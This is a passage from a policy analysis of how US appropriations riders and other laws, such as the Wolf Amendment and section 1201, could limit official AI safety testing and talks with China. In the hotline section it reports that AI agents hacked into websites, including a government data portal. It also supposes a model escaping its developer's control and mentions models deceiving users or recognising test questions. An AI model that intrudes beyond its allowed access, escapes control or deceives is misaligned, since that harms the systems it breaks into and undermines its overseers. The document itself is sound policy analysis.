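| Energy Department laboratories | Compare ways of testing models for dangerous knowledge, such as nuclear weapons design | Energy and Water Development | Limits on Chinese visitors at weapons sites and on aid to some foreign bodies |
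| Defense Department, also called the Department of War | Discuss military AI and crisis communication | Defense | Section 1201 of the fiscal 2000 defence act |

OSTP and the NSC staff both belong to the Executive Office of the President, but separate House subcommittees write their budgets. Wolf chaired the one that funds OSTP, which probably explains why his clause covers OSTP but not the NSC. The NSC also borrows many of its staff from other departments, which often keep paying their salaries. An official at an AI meeting with China may therefore speak for the White House while the State Department or the Pentagon pays their salary.

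CAISI is a small part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Its known work on China has been about Chinese models and has not needed Chinese partners. In September 2025, for example, it published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones. CAISI could do this alone because anyone can download DeepSeek's models. An exchange of testing practices would be different because CAISI's staff would have to explain their own methods to Chinese officials.

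The Energy Department's laboratories have expertise that CAISI lacks. The department's nuclear security agency has worked with American AI companies to check whether their models reveal information useful for building nuclear weapons. Much of that expertise is classified, so the laboratories could share very little of it with China. They could perhaps discuss how to organise such tests without disclosing the test questions.

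### The Wolf Amendment and OSTP

OSTP is the only body in the table that needs a formal exception to hold an ordinary bilateral meeting with Chinese officials about AI. To join the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November, it would have had to consult the FBI and send a certification to Congress by 20 October. It had time to do so, because the leaders had announced the next exchange in September.

The content would have been harder to certify than the date. If the agenda included methods for testing advanced models, the "no risk" test would have been a serious obstacle, because such methods show what American evaluators can detect and, by implication, what they miss. An administration that relies on OLC's 2011 opinion could still send OSTP's director as a diplomat, but it is easier to send the Treasury Secretary instead. This may be one reason the rider has caused no visible trouble for the AI dialogue.

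The incident channel fits the certification process less well, because OSTP could hardly give Congress 30 days' notice of an urgent call, and it is unclear whether one certification could cover a standing channel in advance.

### The 2024 renewal of the science agreement

The 1979 science agreement is the main framework for research between the two governments, but its latest version does little for AI. The last regular five-year extension ran out in August 2023. The Biden administration extended the agreement twice, by six months each time, while it negotiated changes, and let it lapse on 27 August 2024. The two governments signed a new protocol in Beijing on 13 December 2024 and backdated it to the day of the lapse, so it runs until August 2029.

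The State Department described the new version as narrower. It covers only basic research between government bodies and has stronger provisions on researcher safety and data exchange. Officials also said it does not facilitate the development of critical and emerging technologies. AI is on the White House's list of such technologies, along with quantum computing and semiconductors.

Saying that the science agreement "does not facilitate" AI work is weaker than saying that it forbids such work. Still, if officials kept to the State Department's description, an American agency could not use the agreement as the framework for a joint project on AI safety. It would need a separate arrangement, such as the dialogue that Trump and Xi set up in September 2026. An official who stretched the science agreement to cover an AI project would be departing from government policy, but the Antideficiency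 Act would not apply because the exclusion, unlike a rider, does not withhold money.

The distinction between basic research and technology is also hard to apply to AI safety. A mathematical study of why neural networks make mistakes on unfamiliar data looks like basic research, but it could help a developer build a better product. Testing a finished model for dangerous abilities is not basic research in the usual sense, although it is what Bessent wanted to discuss. Cautious officials would probably treat both as outside the agreement.

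### Reports on travel to China

The main limit on CAISI is much lighter. Section 532 of the fiscal 2026 act requires the Commerce Department to report quarterly on staff travel to China. Lokmat Times' *US House of Representatives backs sweeping security curbs on China* (2026) presents this requirement as new, but earlier spending acts also included it.

Section 532 requires the agencies it covers to report employees' trips to China, but not to ask permission or give notice beforehand. Commerce would have to report a CAISI scientist's trip to Beijing for a one-hour meeting, but not a week she spent with the same Chinese officials in Geneva, their visit to her laboratory in Maryland, or daily video calls with them. The requirement covers the whole department, so the Commerce officials who went to Chengdu in July should appear in one of these reports.

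The travel reports give the committees a partial record of contacts, a few months late. A subcommittee chair who disliked a reported contact could ask questions or cut a budget, as Wolf did with OSTP. The reports are a weak limit in law, but a small office like CAISI has reason to care what its appropriators think.

### Section 1201 and contacts between the militaries

The Defense Department has been under a permanent restriction for longer than NASA and OSTP. Congress passed section 1201 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2000 in the autumn of 1999, a few months after the Cox report. The section forbids the Secretary of Defense to authorise contact between the US armed forces and the People's Liberation Army if it would create a national security risk through "inappropriate exposure" to any of twelve subjects.

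A serious conversation about military AI would involve several of the twelve, including nuclear operations, surveillance and reconnaissance, experiments connected with a transformation in warfare, and a general category of other advanced capabilities. The list also covers the release of classified information and access to the department's laboratories. Search and rescue and humanitarian operations are exempt.

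Section 1201 requires the Secretary to judge whether a particular contact would expose too much, whereas the Wolf Amendment starts from a ban on all bilateral work. Congress also requires a yearly certification on whether any contact broke the rule. The law has allowed regular defence policy talks and meetings on avoiding collisions at sea and in the air, which the two militaries have held for years, with interruptions mostly for political reasons.

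An American general could therefore tell a Chinese counterpart that a human must approve every nuclear launch, because that is public policy. But showing how an American command system presents an AI's recommendation to an officer, and how long the officer has to reject it, would probably break the rule. This makes the Shenzhen understanding difficult for either side to verify. The details that would prove human control are mostly the ones section 1201 was written to protect, and Chinese commanders would surely be as unwilling to share theirs.

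The planned memorandum on crisis communication raises fewer problems, since it can set out who calls whom without having to expose any capability. Section 1201 applies only to contacts between the armed forces and the People's Liberation Army, so it did not affect Bessent's conversations or those between the presidents in Lima and Shenzhen.

Lokmat Times reports that the fiscal 2026 spending package bars citizens of China and Russia from Energy Department sites that produce nuclear weapons. It also stops the department from giving financial assistance to any "foreign entity of concern", a label that covers bodies under the Chinese government's control. Since April 2025, a separate defence act has kept Chinese citizens out of the non-public parts of the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, unless the department grants a waiver. Those laboratories would be the natural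 hosts for a meeting on AI and nuclear weapons, but their staff could still meet Chinese specialists elsewhere.

### Proposals aimed at AI

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, introduced the broadest proposal to cut AI ties with China, the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, on 29 January 2025. Nine days earlier, DeepSeek had released R1, a model that performed close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. The bill would ban trade in AI technology between the two countries, American investment in Chinese AI, and AI research by Americans in China or with Chinese institutions. Hawley argued that American money and data that reach Chinese AI will be used against the United States.

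The bill is aimed at companies, universities and individuals. Federal statutes that regulate a "person" do not normally cover the federal government, a presumption that the Supreme Court applied in 2019, so Bessent could probably have kept negotiating. The bill would have done more harm to private work on AI safety. It seems to have no exception for safety research, so an American professor who worked with a colleague at Tsinghua University on stopping models from deceiving their users would be breaking the law. The ban on imports also raised the question of whether downloading a Chinese model, which outside researchers have to do to test it, could be a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

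Hawley's bill appears not to have advanced beyond committee referral, and like Moolenaar's bills, it will expire at the end of this Congress. It was more a statement of position than a likely law, because it would have disrupted many American technology companies as well as universities.

The spending bill for fiscal 2027 would be a more practical place for a limit on official AI work, but the House committee's version leaves the Wolf Amendment unchanged, without adding CAISI to it. The bill would give NIST's main research account, which pays for CAISI, $1 billion, including about $275 million for local projects that members requested. The paragraph on that account sets no condition about China or AI. It caps NIST's spending on official receptions at $5,000, twice what OSTP had for receptions in the year of Holdren's dinner.

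The committee wrote that bill around the time of the Beijing summit, months before the leaders agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel. The fact that the bill does not mention CAISI is therefore not evidence that members approve of the new talks. The Senate's position will also matter.

The annual defence authorisation bill, which sets military policy and usually becomes law, is the other likely vehicle. Section 1201 began in one. No clause on official AI talks with China in the 2027 bill seems to have drawn public attention, but negotiators often add late provisions that neither chamber has debated, so the final text could still include such a clause.

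## What a similar rider on AI safety cooperation could and could not stop

Nobody appears to have introduced a version of the Wolf Amendment for official AI work, but a member of either Appropriations Committee could write one quickly. CAISI is the obvious target because it tests advanced models for the government and is funded in the same division of the spending act as NASA and OSTP. Such a clause would do little to stop Bessent from discussing AI with Beijing, but it could easily stop CAISI's scientists from testing a model with Chinese scientists.

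### An illustrative rider

The following hypothetical clause puts CAISI in NASA's place in section 526 of the 2026 act and condenses the wording. It leaves out OSTP, which the existing rider already covers.

> (a) None of the funds made available by this Act may be used for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to plan or implement a policy, program, order or contract of any kind to work bilaterally in any way with China or any Chinese-owned company, unless a later law specifically authorizes the activity.
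>
> (b) None of these funds may be used to host official Chinese visitors at facilities that the Center owns or uses.
>
> (c) Subsections (a) and (b) do not apply to an activity if the Center, after consulting the FBI, certifies that the activity poses no risk of transferring to China technology, data or other information with national security or economic security implications, and involves no knowing interactions with officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations.
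>
> (d) The Center must send each certification to the Appropriations Committees and the FBI at least 30 days before the activity.

The table applies this clause, the Wolf Amendment, and OMB's grants rule to seven activities. Congress has frozen the grants rule, so the last column assumes that OMB eventually issues it as proposed.

| Activity | Illustrative CAISI rider | Wolf Amendment | OMB's grants rule |
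|---|---|---|---|
| State or Treasury officials discuss AI risk with China | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| The OSTP director co-chairs the AI dialogue | No effect | Requires certification | No effect |
| CAISI and a Chinese institute test a model together | Requires certification | Applies only to OSTP's part in it | Applies only if a grantee does the testing |
| Officials use a hotline for AI incidents | Applies if CAISI staff take part | Applies if OSTP staff take part | No effect |
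| Officials attend a multilateral meeting that includes China | No effect, except at CAISI's own sites | No effect on OSTP | Stops grantees from attending on federal money |
| A federally funded professor writes with a Chinese colleague | Applies only if CAISI puts it in its grant terms | Applies only to NASA grants | Stops the use of any federal grant |
| A company or charity uses its own money | No effect | No effect | No effect |

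### Talks between officials

State Department and Treasury officials could keep discussing AI risk with China, because the rider does not name them and other spending acts fund their departments. But if a CAISI scientist attended the talks to advise the Treasury Secretary on technical points, GAO would probably find that her time violated the rider and the Antideficiency Act, since it counted staff preparation against OSTP in 2011. OLC would probably disagree, because it treats the staff work behind diplomacy as a matter for the President. Its opinion lists fishing limits and missing Israeli soldiers among the subjects that presidents have claimed the sole right to raise with foreign governments, and AI risk would easily qualify.

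Congress could go further and forbid the State Department to discuss AI with China. It tried something similar around 1990, when it restricted spending on talks with any Palestine Liberation Organization official who, to the President's knowledge, had taken a direct part in terrorism. President George H. W. Bush signed that law but objected to the restriction on constitutional grounds. A ban on discussing a whole subject with the Chinese government would intrude more on the president's power over diplomacy, and *Zivotofsky* gives a president decent support for ignoring it.

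Nobody outside the government could easily sue over the scientist's advice, and the Justice Department would be unlikely to prosecute her for following OLC's legal guidance. The Appropriations Committees could still ask GAO for a legal opinion and cut CAISI's budget the next year.

If Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, co-chaired the AI dialogue without a certification, GAO would presumably repeat its finding about Holdren. OLC could also repeat its opinion, which expressly allowed Holdren to co-chair the Innovation Dialogue. Kratsios could avoid the dispute by certifying the meeting 30 days ahead and leaving test methods off the agenda.

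CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, to co-manage CAISI in about April 2026. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men. If OSTP paid for any of their work on a joint project with China, the Wolf Amendment would apply to that work even without a new rider. The amendment does not name the Cyber Director's office, so the ban might not cover the same work if that office paid for it.

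### Testing a model together

Suppose CAISI and a state laboratory in Shanghai agree to run the same tests on the same model and compare results. They choose a Chinese model that anyone can download, so neither side has to expose a private one. The illustrative rider covers this project from the first planning session. CAISI could perhaps certify it if the two sides used only published test questions, since they would share nothing that was not already public. If they used CAISI's unpublished questions, nobody could honestly certify "no risk", because the Chinese side would learn from them what American testers look for.

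GAO would easily find a violation if CAISI went ahead without certifying, and OLC would probably not defend the project. In its 2011 opinion, OLC accepted that Congress could refuse to pay for a conference on meeting energy targets that the two governments had already agreed on, and a joint laboratory test is more like that conference than like a negotiation. According to the GAO opinion attached to Armstrong's testimony, the Justice Department told Wolf in June 2011 that section 1340 was a valid limit where it did not interfere with diplomacy. An employee who ignored the rider would therefore risk discipline without the legal backing that Holdren had.

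The administration might describe the test as groundwork for negotiations. OLC protected efforts to find out how well an agreement is working to prepare for the next round of talks, so a single pilot test of whether the two countries' methods give comparable results might qualify. A permanent testing programme probably would not.

Bessent's plan to exchange best practices on testing is harder to classify. OLC protected the Innovation Dialogue, which OSTP had described as a forum for sharing best practices. US and Chinese officials who explain to each other how their governments test models are therefore probably conducting diplomacy. If they run the tests together, they are probably doing work that Congress can refuse to fund.

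The grants rule would cover a university that CAISI paid, through a grant or similar award, to do the American half of the testing, but it does not cover CAISI's own employees.

### A hotline for AI incidents

Neither government has said who will answer calls on the AI incident channel. If State Department or NSC staff answer them, the illustrative rider would not affect the calls.

CAISI could matter in a call between Washington and Beijing because the caller may need technical evidence. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote after OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. LaRoche thought it unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. An official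 giving that assurance would want an engineer on the call to explain what the agents had done and why.

Under the rider, CAISI would have to certify that engineer's part in the call 30 days in advance, with no exception for emergencies, and GAO applies such laws as written. OLC's position is strongest here, because the office described meetings about joint responses to the 2011 nuclear accident in Japan as "quintessential diplomatic activities". A president could put the engineer on the call, and nobody could stop it in time. But Congress could probably stop CAISI from maintaining a permanent technical link, such as an automatic exchange of incident data.

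A lack of information would be a bigger obstacle to a useful hotline than the rider. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that AI companies in both countries do not supply the information the channel would need. No federal law specifically requires American AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. If the government does not know that a model has escaped its developer's control, it cannot warn Beijing.

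### Multilateral meetings, professors and private money

CAISI could attend a testing workshop with Britain, Singapore and China, just as NASA staff kept going to United Nations meetings after 2011. GAO would have no reason to object unless CAISI's staff met separately with the Chinese delegation.

Hosting the workshop would be harder. CAISI uses NIST's campus in Maryland, so a strict lawyer might apply the hosting ban in subsection (b) to any Chinese official who visits the campus, even one there to compare measurement standards. OLC would resist applying the ban to diplomats, since it concluded in 1995 that Congress could not dictate where the President conducts diplomatic relations.

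A CAISI scientist could fly to the workshop, but the grants rule would bar researchers outside the government from charging their tickets to a federal grant if a Chinese state institution took part, unless the agency made an exception.

Suppose that the professor, who holds a National Science Foundation grant, wants to work with a colleague at a state university in Hangzhou on a paper about detecting deception by AI models. The illustrative rider would not affect her. CAISI could copy NASA and make its own grantees promise not to collaborate with China, but Lee and Hedlin put its yearly budget at $15 million, so it cannot have many grantees. OMB's rule would stop her from spending the grant on the paper, and adding a British co-author would not change that.

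OLC's argument would not protect the professor, because she does not represent the President. GAO would have little to examine, since the Antideficiency Act binds officials. But her funding agency could disallow the costs or end the award, and the Justice Department or a whistleblower could sue under the False Claims Act if she or her university had knowingly made a false promise. She probably knows less about the government's testing methods than anyone at CAISI, yet she faces the most credible threat of enforcement in the seven cases.

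Neither rider covers a company or charity that spends its own money, and OMB would leave non-federal money alone, though export controls would still apply. To stop private cooperation on AI safety, Congress would need a law that regulates private conduct, such as Senator Hawley's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act* (2025), which would amend the federal criminal code. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation, an organisation could be fined up to $100 million, and offenders could lose federal benefits for five years. The Justice Department could enforce a law like that against a company's laboratory, which it could not do with a spending rider.

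Private exchanges can produce research and build some trust, but they cannot commit either government. If a CAISI employee joined one on work time, the rider could apply to her part in it.

### What the rider would do to an agreement

Across the seven cases, Congress has the least control over talks between officials and the most over tests and grant spending. The two presidents have agreed mostly to hold talks, so a rider on CAISI would leave those agreements nearly intact. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) notes that the September measures have no enforcement or verification mechanisms, and treats them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduce the risk of accidental escalation.

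The rider would matter much more if the two governments agreed on a limit that someone had to check. For example, they might promise not to release any model that gives substantial help with making biological weapons, and want to verify that both sides tested their models for this properly.

Negotiating the limit would be diplomacy, which OLC would protect. CAISI could test American models and downloadable Chinese models without China's involvement. But it would need Beijing's help to examine a Chinese model before release, and it would need to compare methods with the Chinese testers to know whether passing their tests meant the same as passing its own. The rider would cover both. American officials could then assess China's compliance to prepare for the next round of talks, and OLC would protect that work too, but they would have to rely on intelligence reports and China's own account.

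Verification also usually has to be reciprocal. If American testers could visit a Chinese laboratory, Beijing would expect its own officials to be able to visit CAISI, and subsection (b) would require a "no risk" certification for each of their visits. Chinese negotiators might reasonably hesitate to accept a promise of access on those terms.

Congress might not need a rider to stop such a programme, because it can decline to fund expensive work. OLC's argument covers only money Congress has otherwise appropriated. Lee and Hedlin compare CAISI's $15 million with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute, which suggests that CAISI could not verify a serious agreement without a larger budget.

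### How far caution would spread

NASA read the 2011 ban as broadly as it could. CAISI is smaller and more vulnerable to political pressure, so its lawyers would probably be at least as cautious in reading a similar ban.

Working alone, CAISI might find a way to make a downloadable Chinese model give detailed instructions for attacking a power grid. The testing would not be bilateral, but CAISI would normally then warn the developer privately and agree on a publication date that allows time for a fix, and this could count as coordinating with a Chinese-owned company. CAISI could argue, probably correctly, that a one-way warning is not a joint programme, but agreeing on a date looks more like cooperation. A cautious lawyer might tell the staff to publish without warning the developer or to say nothing.

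In OLC's view, regulating a Chinese company is not cooperation, so if American law required every developer to submit models for testing, CAISI could test a Chinese company's model before its release in the United States. If testing were voluntary, the same arrangement would look like a contract with a Chinese-owned company. Since American AI companies still largely regulate themselves, the rider could make it harder for CAISI to examine the foreign models that worry Congress most.

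Outside CAISI the effect would probably be smaller. The studies of the NIH investigations suggest that scientists give up lawful work when they fear for their careers, but a rider on one small office would not threaten many careers. The fear would spread further if OMB's rule also took effect, because a university lawyer might treat any AI safety paper with a Chinese author as a risk.

### How a President could still proceed

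Certification would be the easiest way to hold meetings with a modest agenda. CAISI could limit them to public models and published tests, much as NASA kept the Chang'e-4 exchange narrow enough to certify.

A president could also give the work to another body. The rider limits money "for" CAISI, so the Energy Department's laboratories could compare test methods with China, subject to their own rules on secrecy and visitors. The White House could also send other officials. CNA reports that in October Trump made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his AI czar, and neither rider names Clayton's office. Moving the project to a different part of NIST would be riskier, because if the same scientists did the work, GAO might conclude that CAISI was still doing it.

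A third option is to bring in another country. If Britain's institute ran the tests with CAISI and the Shanghai laboratory as full participants, the project would be multilateral and the rider would not apply. Britain would have to agree, and China might object to facing two allied countries. The Chinese testers would also get the same information the rider was supposed to protect, perhaps with fewer checks, since nobody would have to consult the FBI.

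Finally, a president could rely on OLC's opinion to disregard the rider when officials conduct diplomacy. Obama did this in 2011, and Congress then cut OSTP's budget by a third. An equivalent cut would take $5 million from CAISI, which has little to spare. If a president moved the work elsewhere, appropriators could respond by naming more agencies in the next year's rider.

The politics of such a fight would differ from 2011. Democrats take over both chambers in January, and many of them want more official contact with China on AI. In September, 29 House Democrats sent the administration a letter asking for a "sustained and substantive" dialogue, according to Anews' *US House Democrats urge Trump administration for AI diplomacy with China* (2026). Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, was one of the letter's leaders, according to the committee Democrats'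 *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* describes a similar request from Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, and 16 colleagues for a formal agreement on developing, testing and using the most advanced models.

These Democrats do not write the spending bills, but they make their party's appropriators less likely to add a rider on their own initiative. A Republican could still ask for one in the final negotiations, and few members would block a large bill over a small office. Trump may also be less able to offer China other things. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts expect political changes in Washington, new chip controls and an unfinished tariff deal to test the détente.

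### The case for a rider

No one seems to have published an argument for a China rider on CAISI, so the case for one has to come from people who want to limit related contacts.

The strongest argument for such a rider is probably that cooperation would leak capabilities. Testers know which questions work, which ones models have learned to recognise, and which dangers nobody can yet measure. A Chinese counterpart could use that knowledge to train a model that passes the tests, or to find weaknesses in American models. Some of it comes out in conversation, and the House Select Committee on China has made the same point about informal know-how in NASA research. An agency can't check a conversation in advance as it can a document.

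Supporters of talks accept part of this argument. Representatives Sam Liccardo and Kevin Kiley of California proposed a bill in September to promote AI safety work with China. According to IANS's *US bill seeks AI safety pact with China*, the bill would prohibit participants from sharing proprietary intellectual property, sensitive security information, or anything that could help with distillation. Supporters of talks think American experts can keep those secrets while discussing other things. A supporter of the rider would doubt it, and the disagreement is partly about how well a small group of scientists can guard secrets when under pressure to make an exchange work.

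Espionage makes the doubt more reasonable. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes proposals for cooperation alongside mistrust and accusations of AI theft. SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies* reports that at a 2025 hearing, Moolenaar called AI "the strategic technology at the center" of a new Cold War. He did not mention joint safety tests, but if every exchange helps a rival, the government should start from a ban and make officials justify exceptions.

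Liccardo uses the Cold War to reach the opposite conclusion. He told IANS that Americans should talk to China, without trusting or agreeing with it, for the same reason they talked to the Soviet Union, "because all of our lives depend on it". The analogy cannot settle the argument, because Cold War governments kept most weapons research secret from each other but also negotiated over the weapons. The question is whether a particular safety test is more like the research or the negotiation.

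A third argument is that Washington could gain leverage by holding back CAISI's expertise until Beijing acted against distillation or accepted verified limits. That expertise may be useful to China, since Lee and Hedlin find that it has no central AI safety body like CAISI and divides the job among several regulators. A negotiator can also gain from being able to say that Congress will not allow something. But a rider is a poor tool for this because, like the Wolf Amendment, it would set no conditions for lifting the ban, and the committees that renewed it would not take part in the negotiations.

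### The case against a rider

The main objection to such a rider is that the United States would lose warning of dangers it shares with China. The former US officials in Chow's report valued the talks for what Washington could learn, and it would probably learn more from technical contacts than from formal meetings. An American tester who spent a week watching a Chinese laboratory evaluate a model would learn what its staff considered dangerous and how well they could detect it. China would learn too, and which side gained more would depend on which was ahead. If American testing methods are better, China would learn more about methods, while the United States would learn more about risks from China.

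In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before something goes wrong. Their argument applies particularly against the 30-day notice period, because people who have to request permission for every conversation do not form that habit. A supporter of the rider could reply that diplomats can stay in regular contact without CAISI. That is true for reassurance and for passing on warnings, but less so for working out what a malfunctioning model has done.

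Liccardo's point about timing may be the strongest objection to a rider modelled on the Wolf Amendment. He told IANS that "a lot of technical work must begin now", before political leaders can usefully negotiate, because the two countries will need shared safety metrics, testing standards and ways to verify compliance. The rider would let the presidents meet but make the specialists wait, so the leaders could promise limits before anyone had worked out how to measure them.

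Supporters of a rider can reply that this harm is remote. The Straits Times quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, who considers "some kind of arms control treaty for AI" very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Lee and Hedlin also expect binding, verifiable agreements to take a long time. If so, a ban on joint testing in 2027 would prevent very little that would otherwise have happened that year.

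That reply depends on Congress removing the rider when an agreement became possible, and the long life of the Wolf Amendment suggests that it might not. A rider that did little harm when Congress adopted it could still be in force when two governments needed their testers to work together at short notice. On balance, the leakage argument justifies strict rules about what CAISI may share, but not stopping the work by default. A reader who thinks that no American team can follow such rules would disagree.

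### Drafting choices that would change the result

A safety exception would make the biggest difference to the hotline. Congress could add, for example: "Subsection (a) does not apply to communications needed to prevent, identify or respond to an incident in which an AI system threatens human life or critical infrastructure, if the Center reports them to the Committees within 15 days." CAISI's engineer could then lawfully join an urgent call, and the committees would still learn of it. The exception would not cover routine joint tests unless Congress also included work to prepare for incidents, and an official could stretch that broader wording to cover almost anything.

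For joint testing, the certification standard matters most. Congress could replace "no risk" with a list of things that CAISI must not share, such as unpublished test questions, model weights and classified information. The Liccardo–Kiley bill uses such a list, and it would have the State and Commerce Departments update Congress monthly on the negotiations instead of certifying each meeting in advance. CAISI could then plan a year's work with a Chinese institute. The list would be hard to write because methods change quickly, and a detail that is harmless this year could be sensitive next year. Congress could let the Commerce Secretary revise the list after consulting the FBI.

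Replacing "bilateral" with "bilateral or multilateral", as OMB does, would stop CAISI from working with China through a third country. It would also bar CAISI from any international body on AI standards or safety that China joined, leaving other governments to write the rules there. A narrower version could forbid CAISI to use a third country as a go-between for work it could not do with China directly.

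Congress would also have to decide whom to name. Trump ordered agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies still use the old term. A new name alone would probably not free the centre from the rider, but moving its staff and duties to the White House might. A careful drafter would therefore cover "any successor office" and anyone who performs the same functions. Naming the whole Commerce Department would make the rider harder to evade, but it would also restrict the officials who confront Beijing over distillation, unless the clause kept OLC's distinction between cooperation and other contacts.

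Extending the ban to the State Department or the Treasury would weaken it in practice, because OLC would advise the President to ignore its main application. A rider that expressly exempted negotiations would probably bind more firmly, since it would avoid the constitutional dispute and leave officials with no credible legal argument for ignoring the rest. Anyone who wanted to prevent joint testing would therefore do well to include that exemption.

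Congress should also decide whether the rider covers grantees and Chinese universities, two questions the Wolf Amendment left to NASA. One sentence could limit the rider to CAISI's own employees, or extend it to grantees with clear rules on joint papers.

If Congress passed the Liccardo–Kiley bill, which IANS describes as removing legal barriers to narrowly defined safety discussions, supporters of cooperation might be able to use it as the later law that subsection (a) requires. But, as with the Wolf Amendment, the bill would have to state that it applies despite later riders.
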